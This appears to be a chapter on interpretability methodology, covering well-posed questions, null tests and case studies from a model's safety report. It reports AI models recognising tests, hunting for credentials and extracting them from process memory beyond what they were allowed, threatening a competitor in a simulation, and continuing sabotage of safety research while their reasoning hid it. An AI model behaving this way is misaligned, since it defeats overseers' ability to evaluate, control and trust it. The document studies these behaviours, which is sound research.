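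The sceptical reply is a good objection to inferring a deceiver from an active feature alone. The three chats still differ, though, because the network has to produce a villain's lines in one, a suspicious answer in another and a false answer in the third. The engineer can investigate these differences without using the word "deceive". They can test whether the network represents the claim as false, and whether it treats the claim as fiction, as the user's statement or as the current speaker's sincere reply. They can also change either of these states and check whether the customer then learns about the accident. A sceptic and someone who believes that Claude has a mind could agree on the results of all these tests and on how to repair the assistant, and still disagree about whether anyone had lied.

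## How to judge whether a question about a model's cognition is well posed

People who disagree about whether language models have minds can still agree on which results would count as a yes to a question about one, if someone states the question precisely enough. A well-posed question meets this standard. "Is the model's deception feature active?" doesn't, because the engineer with the used-car reply could measure many different things and call any of them the answer. To get a better question, the engineer can work through six steps:

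1. Restate the question so that it names the internal state, the layers and positions, the inputs, and whose state it is supposed to be.
2. Write down what a yes and a no each predict.
3. Run the same method on a null case, where there is nothing to find.
4. Change the state and check the predictions.
5. Repeat the test on new kinds of input.
6. Look for another description that fits the results equally well, and see whether it reverses the answer.

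The requirement for predictions that could fail comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The null cases come from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), and much of the rest comes from Joshi and colleagues. None of these sources gives the whole list. Naming whose state it is and asking whether the answer reverses are additions based on the persona experiments and the example of the eggs and cubes.

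### Stating the question

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to begin with an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if someone could measure it perfectly. In the used car example, it could be how far the activations after layer 40 extend along a certain direction, at the last token of the customer's question. The engineer would find the direction by comparing the assistant's known lies with its honest replies to similar questions. This estimand specifies the state, where to measure it, and on which inputs. It is also specific to the assistant, because the examples exclude villains' lines and users' lies.

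The engineer then has to decide what to ask about this quantity. Joshi and colleagues use a ladder of three kinds of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for the study of causes:

| Kind | Question about the used car |
|---|---|
| Association | Do false replies tend to have higher readings than honest ones? |
| Intervention | Does lowering the reading make false replies less common? |
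| Counterfactual | Would this customer have heard about the accident if the reading had been lower? |

Evidence for one row doesn't establish the next. In their example, a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be read from that layer, but an earlier layer could cause both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer does influence refusal. But it may not be the only route to refusal, and the same edit may fail on a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards).

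Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the model itself, not the software around it. It must refer to things that exist in the network, whether or not they give anyone a feeling of understanding. It must trace the causal steps from input to output, and it must be falsifiable.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. Behavioural faithfulness only requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness requires its intermediate steps to match the model's activations, layer by layer. For example, one explanation might be that the assistant worked out that the car was damaged and hid the damage, and another that it overlooked the seller's notes. Both predict the same false reply, but only the first predicts that the middle layers represent the car as damaged and that changing this representation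 would affect the reply.

These conditions define a field of research, so a question can be well posed without meeting all of them. For example, "Would the assistant admit the accident if the customer asked twice?" is clear but does not concern mechanisms.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found small regions of the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations. A scan measures so many regions that a few will match any pattern by chance. The analysis hadn't corrected for this.

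*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar experiment on BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for signs that it distinguished positive from negative ones. Many of its activation patterns correlated with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The usual statistical correction would remove the correlations, but it wouldn't help with findings that are well above chance but no better than those from a random network. Labels for sparse autoencoders can have this problem, since they often score about as well on random networks as on trained ones.

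Suppose the engineer's probe for deception is right 74% of the time. That looks good next to 50% for guessing. But if the same kind of probe reaches 71% on random networks, most of the success comes from the words in the text, which a random network passes on in scrambled form. To find out whether the remaining difference could be luck, the engineer can train the probe on several random networks and calculate

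p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks reaches 74%, p is 1/21, or just under 5%. If three do, p is 4/21, or 19%. A low p-value means that training probably contributed to the probe's success, but not that the model uses the information the probe detects.

Different null cases answer different questions:

| Null case | If the method succeeds here too |
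|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | Learning may have nothing to do with the finding |
| A checkpoint from early in training | The finding may be older than the ability it is supposed to explain |
| The same activations with shuffled labels | The method can fit almost anything |
| Randomly rotated activations | The finding doesn't depend on particular neurons |
| Steering with an unrelated direction | Any push of that size may have the same effect |

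Many of these are cheap. Shuffling labels or rotating activations requires no retraining, and researchers can reuse activations they have already saved.

### Explanations that tie

A finding can pass every null test and still have several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the problem with a simple formula. The researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

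L(e) = average over the questions of D(the network's answer, e's answer)

In an interchange test, D is 0 if the explanation predicts the output after a swap and 1 if it doesn't, so L is one minus the accuracy. If the explanation predicts the output for 870 of 1,000 swaps, L is 0.13. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest L.

In the network that adds three numbers, for example, two explanations tied until a second source input separated them. If one explanation is perfect, running fewer tests can never break a tie, so a researcher who tests only easy cases is more likely to find several explanations tied for best and report whichever came first.

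Ties between explanations have two main causes. Methods that only read activations often allow too many explanations, so it helps to allow only simple probes or small circuits. Interventions can leave ties when two parts of the network can each produce the false reply without the other. The engineer then needs better interventions, such as removing both parts at once. If ties remain, the researchers recommend reporting all the surviving explanations.

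A tie between explanations doesn't matter if they all imply the same answer to the question. In the example of the eggs and cubes, every description of the layer implies that red makes the word "rube" more likely, but whether the layer has a rube feature depends on the description.

Explanations that fit familiar prompts equally well may give different predictions on new inputs, so testing new inputs can sometimes distinguish between them. Joshi and colleagues mention circuits that researchers found by suppressing a behaviour on one set of prompts and that proved brittle on others. In the used-car example, a direction that works on lies about accidents should also be tested on lies about deliveries and test results.

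### "Does the model know it is being tested?"

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results say little about how it will treat customers. Anthropic examined this in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a long safety report on the model. "Know" can mean several things here, and the card has evidence on three of them:

| Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model mentions it | In unprompted tests by outside evaluators, an early version raised the possibility 12% of the time |
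| The model can tell if someone asks | Asked to pick out real user sessions from imitations, it was right 78% of the time |
| Its activations indicate it during a reply | 7.6% of turns in Anthropic's audits showed signs of awareness, mostly unspoken |

The third meaning is the hardest to test. In the audits, another AI model played the user, and sometimes the developer, in scenarios from a list that Anthropic largely wrote by hand. Anthropic removed the transcripts in which the scenario or the instructions mentioned testing. It then used an activation verbaliser, a model that describes activations in words, on the activations at the colon after "Assistant", where the network often stores information about its upcoming reply. A grader searched the descriptions for statements such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". The grader found no sign of awareness of being tested,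 spoken or unspoken, in 83.0% of turns, and 9.4% were ambiguous.

The measured frequency of unspoken awareness depends on whether we count conversations or complete investigations. In the same audits, it appeared at least once in about 29% of conversations and in a majority of complete investigations, though some investigations end with a debriefing that discusses testing openly.

Anthropic also built a probe, using as its direction the average difference in activations between prompts that announced a test and matching prompts that didn't. The probe was somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's descriptions, and none of the percentages above come from it. Anthropic used it to select example transcripts where the verbaliser's description mentioned a test and the probe's reading was in the top 5%.

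The results from a third tool, a sparse autoencoder, also differed from the verbaliser's. In one training episode, the verbaliser described thoughts about a grader on roughly 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no feature for graders in the autoencoder. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small. That is plausible, but with three tools giving such different readings, nobody can yet identify one internal state as the feature for being tested.

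As a null case, Anthropic used 465 transcripts of its own staff working with the model on code. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, showed unspoken awareness of being tested. This is good evidence that the verbaliser doesn't report test awareness indiscriminately. But coding sessions differ from audits in many ways besides being real. The audits involve threats of shutdown and attempts to buy enriched uranium, and Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with high stakes. If the verbaliser gave false alarms on 5% of such conversations, they could account for about two thirds of the 7.6%.

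In one scenario, a customer of a credit union asks to add a beneficiary to an account, and small hints suggest that he may be planning suicide. The model's written reasoning treats him as a person in distress, and the reply gently offers crisis lines, but the verbaliser described an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric". A closer comparison would need real conversations with customers in distress, to show whether the verbaliser also gives such descriptions when nobody is testing the model.

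To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed three directions in an early version of the model. The directions came from prompts about recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, served as controls. Suppressing each of the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with harmful requests. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with suppression, the early version misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

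These results fit the view that awareness of a test restrains the model a little. They also fit the simpler explanation that prompts about tests and monitoring share a general sense of caution, and that a less cautious model would help with more harmful requests in any setting. Suppressing the same directions in real conversations would help to separate these explanations. If the model's willingness to help with harmful requests rose by the same amount there, the effect wouldn't depend on recognising tests.

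In the uranium scenario, the verbaliser's output included the phrase "constructed dialogue for training or evaluation purposes". This suggests another rival description, that the network represents the conversation as made up without representing that anyone is assessing it. If that description is right, the answer to "does it know it is being tested?" would be no for such turns. A novelist's invented dialogue would be a good input for telling the two descriptions apart, because it is artificial but tests nothing.

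The evidence supports a narrower answer: Mythos Preview's activations sometimes indicate that a conversation looks like a test, usually without the text mentioning it. How often this changes the model's behavior is unknown. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that evoked the most unspoken awareness and the others. When it tested the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again found significant awareness that the model didn't always put into words.

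### What the feature for risk does

An employee asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model didn't have the credentials to sign it and said so. The employee replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and peaked when the model suggested tools for copying that memory.

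Someone who hears that "the feature for risk was active" could take the feature for a drive towards risky actions, a warning against them, or a record of the topic. Each of these predicts something different when researchers change the feature's strength:

| Reading | Suppress the feature | Amplify the feature |
|---|---|---|
| It drives risky actions | Less searching for credentials | More searching |
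| It restrains the model | More searching | Less searching |
| It only records the topic | No change | No change |
| What Anthropic found | Less searching | Less searching |

The result refutes all three, at least for this transcript. The two kinds of change also worked differently. With the feature suppressed, the model didn't consider searching the computer's memory and instead tried ordinary ways to finish the task. With the feature amplified, it often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused.

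Suppression alone would have suggested that the feature drives risky actions, while amplification alone would have suggested that it prevents them. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature brings the risky idea to mind at low strength, but at high strength its negative associations lead to refusal. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour before refusals became dominant at higher strengths, which fits this account well. Anthropic also cites the ten emotion directions closest to the feature, which were all negative, such as "hateful" and "disgusted". The similarities were small, though, at 0.13 for the closest.

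So the question "does the feature for risk make the model take risks?" can only be answered for a particular strength and context. The same is true of questions about emotions. In the earlier experiment with Sonnet 4.5, adding a "calm" direction made blackmail less common. But in Mythos Preview, adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, such as deleting files without being asked, while adding frustration or paranoia made them less common. The model seems to have deliberated less often when relaxed, and deliberating usually prevented the damage.

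### "Does the model have a goal?"

Anthropic found no significant evidence that Mythos Preview has coherent misaligned goals. It also recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, in which the model did things like search for credentials or get around restrictions. Anthropic is fairly confident that in these incidents the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

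The question has trouble at the first step of the procedure because researchers don't know what internal state to look for, whereas for awareness of tests they had at least three candidate tools for finding it. There may be no such state for goals, since a model could pursue something through habits that no single state represents. If so, "where is the model's goal feature?" presupposes something false, and replying "it has none" would be dangerously misleading because the model would still be pursuing something.

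Several other things can also look like a goal, including an instruction in the prompt. In a simulation by Andon Labs, an outside testing company, each model ran a vending machine business and was told that only the most profitable would stay in operation. An early version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then threatened to cut off its supplies. These tactics were quite ruthless, but the aim of beating the others came from the prompt.

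A model can also continue a pattern that has already begun. Outside testers looked for attempts by Mythos Preview to undermine AI safety research and found none when it started from scratch. They then gave it records in which an AI had already begun to interfere in small ways. An early version continued the interference in 12% of cases, a later version in 7%, and Opus 4.6 in 3%. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued it, its actions didn't match its written reasoning. A model with a standing goal of obstructing research should sometimes start interfering on its own, so the lack of interference when it started from scratch is evidence against such a goal. The testers warn that the model may have recognised the tests, and that it may interfere very rarely or only when it is confident that nobody will notice.

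A behavioural version of the question is easier to test because it doesn't require finding an internal state. Suppose the employee tells the model, halfway through its search for credentials, that a colleague has already signed the change. A model that is trying to finish the employee's task should stop, because the task no longer needs doing, but one with a habit of getting round whatever blocks it may well go on. A model that stopped here and found new ways to finish many other tasks would have a goal in one useful sense, regardless of its internal states.

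The results of such tests depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Before letting its staff use the model freely, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing it for serious problems and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviours appeared only later, in long sessions of real work that the tests hadn't imitated well.

### What researchers should ask

Researchers also disagree about which well-posed questions are worth studying. Barez and colleagues identify six orientations in the field. Much of the disagreement is about whether to take networks apart, start from practical problems, study large-scale patterns or test behaviour first.

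Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for studying the internals of neural networks. Someone who sees only a model's outputs has to trust it based on its track record, which is a poor guide to new situations. They also argue that the internals contain structure to find, because a network that does well on new data has learned regularities in the world, and these allow a shorter description of the network than a list of everything it does.

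But a short description can be unintelligible, like a compressed file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the assumption that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. They admit that this is a conjecture and that reverse engineering is hopeless unless it is true. Progress in reverse engineering has also been slow. Dictionaries of features still leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and networks often compensate when researchers remove a part.

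These difficulties are among the reasons Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, explains the change. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and chooses a proxy task, a smaller task on today's models that shows objectively whether a method works. It had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and concluded that it would have learned more by trying to use the autoencoders.

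The main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, its misalignment rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and outperformed sparse autoencoders. The researchers could learn that the original result was unreliable without understanding most of the network.

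The pragmatic approach can fail when success on the proxy doesn't mean success on the real problem. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss every lie told without such a thought. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal methods can help predict when success on a proxy will carry over to new cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a useful result can still be spurious if it hasn't been checked with a null test. The 8% is an example, because suppressing caution in general might also have raised the rate. Google DeepMind itself calls such side effects a core difficulty of this work.

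Some proxy tasks do test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The right answer was known, which is otherwise not the case for questions about a model's goals. If a method can't find a planted goal, it can't be relied on to show that another model has no hidden goals. A method that does find the planted goal may still miss goals that arise by themselves, because those may be harder to find.

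Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that researchers should study networks from the top down because they are complex systems, much as weather forecasters study fronts and pressure systems without following individual molecules. Researchers would start with a large-scale property, such as honesty, and look for patterns across many neurons that correlate with it. Researchers found the direction that exposed the problem with Sonnet 4.5's tests in roughly this way, so the approach can work even when the smaller parts are not understood.

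However, a human concept may not match how the network divides things up. Researchers probed the Othello network for black and white discs, for example, but it represented discs as the mover's or the opponent's. The probe for test awareness in Mythos Preview also started from a human concept, and it was noisy. Researchers have tested "honesty" and "awareness" in networks much less thoroughly than forecasters have tested pressure systems, which they have checked against the weather every day for more than a century.

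Others would begin with behaviour. Friedman and Duede argued that researchers can't tell what an internal state represents without studying what the model does in many contexts. Models also harm people through their behaviour, which is often easier to study. The incidents with Mythos Preview support this view, since Anthropic learned of them by monitoring what the model did, then used features and verbalisers to investigate why.

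Sonnet 4.5 is the obvious objection, because its perfect behaviour misled the testers. Barez and colleagues also doubt that behavioural methods can handle deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. In the used-car case, the engineer should probably still start by changing the prompt. If the assistant admits the accident whenever the seller's notes are short and clear, it was most likely misreading the original notes. If it makes the same false claim however clearly the notes describe the damage, more prompts may not reveal whether it ignores the notes or hides what they contain, and the engineer will have to look at the activations.
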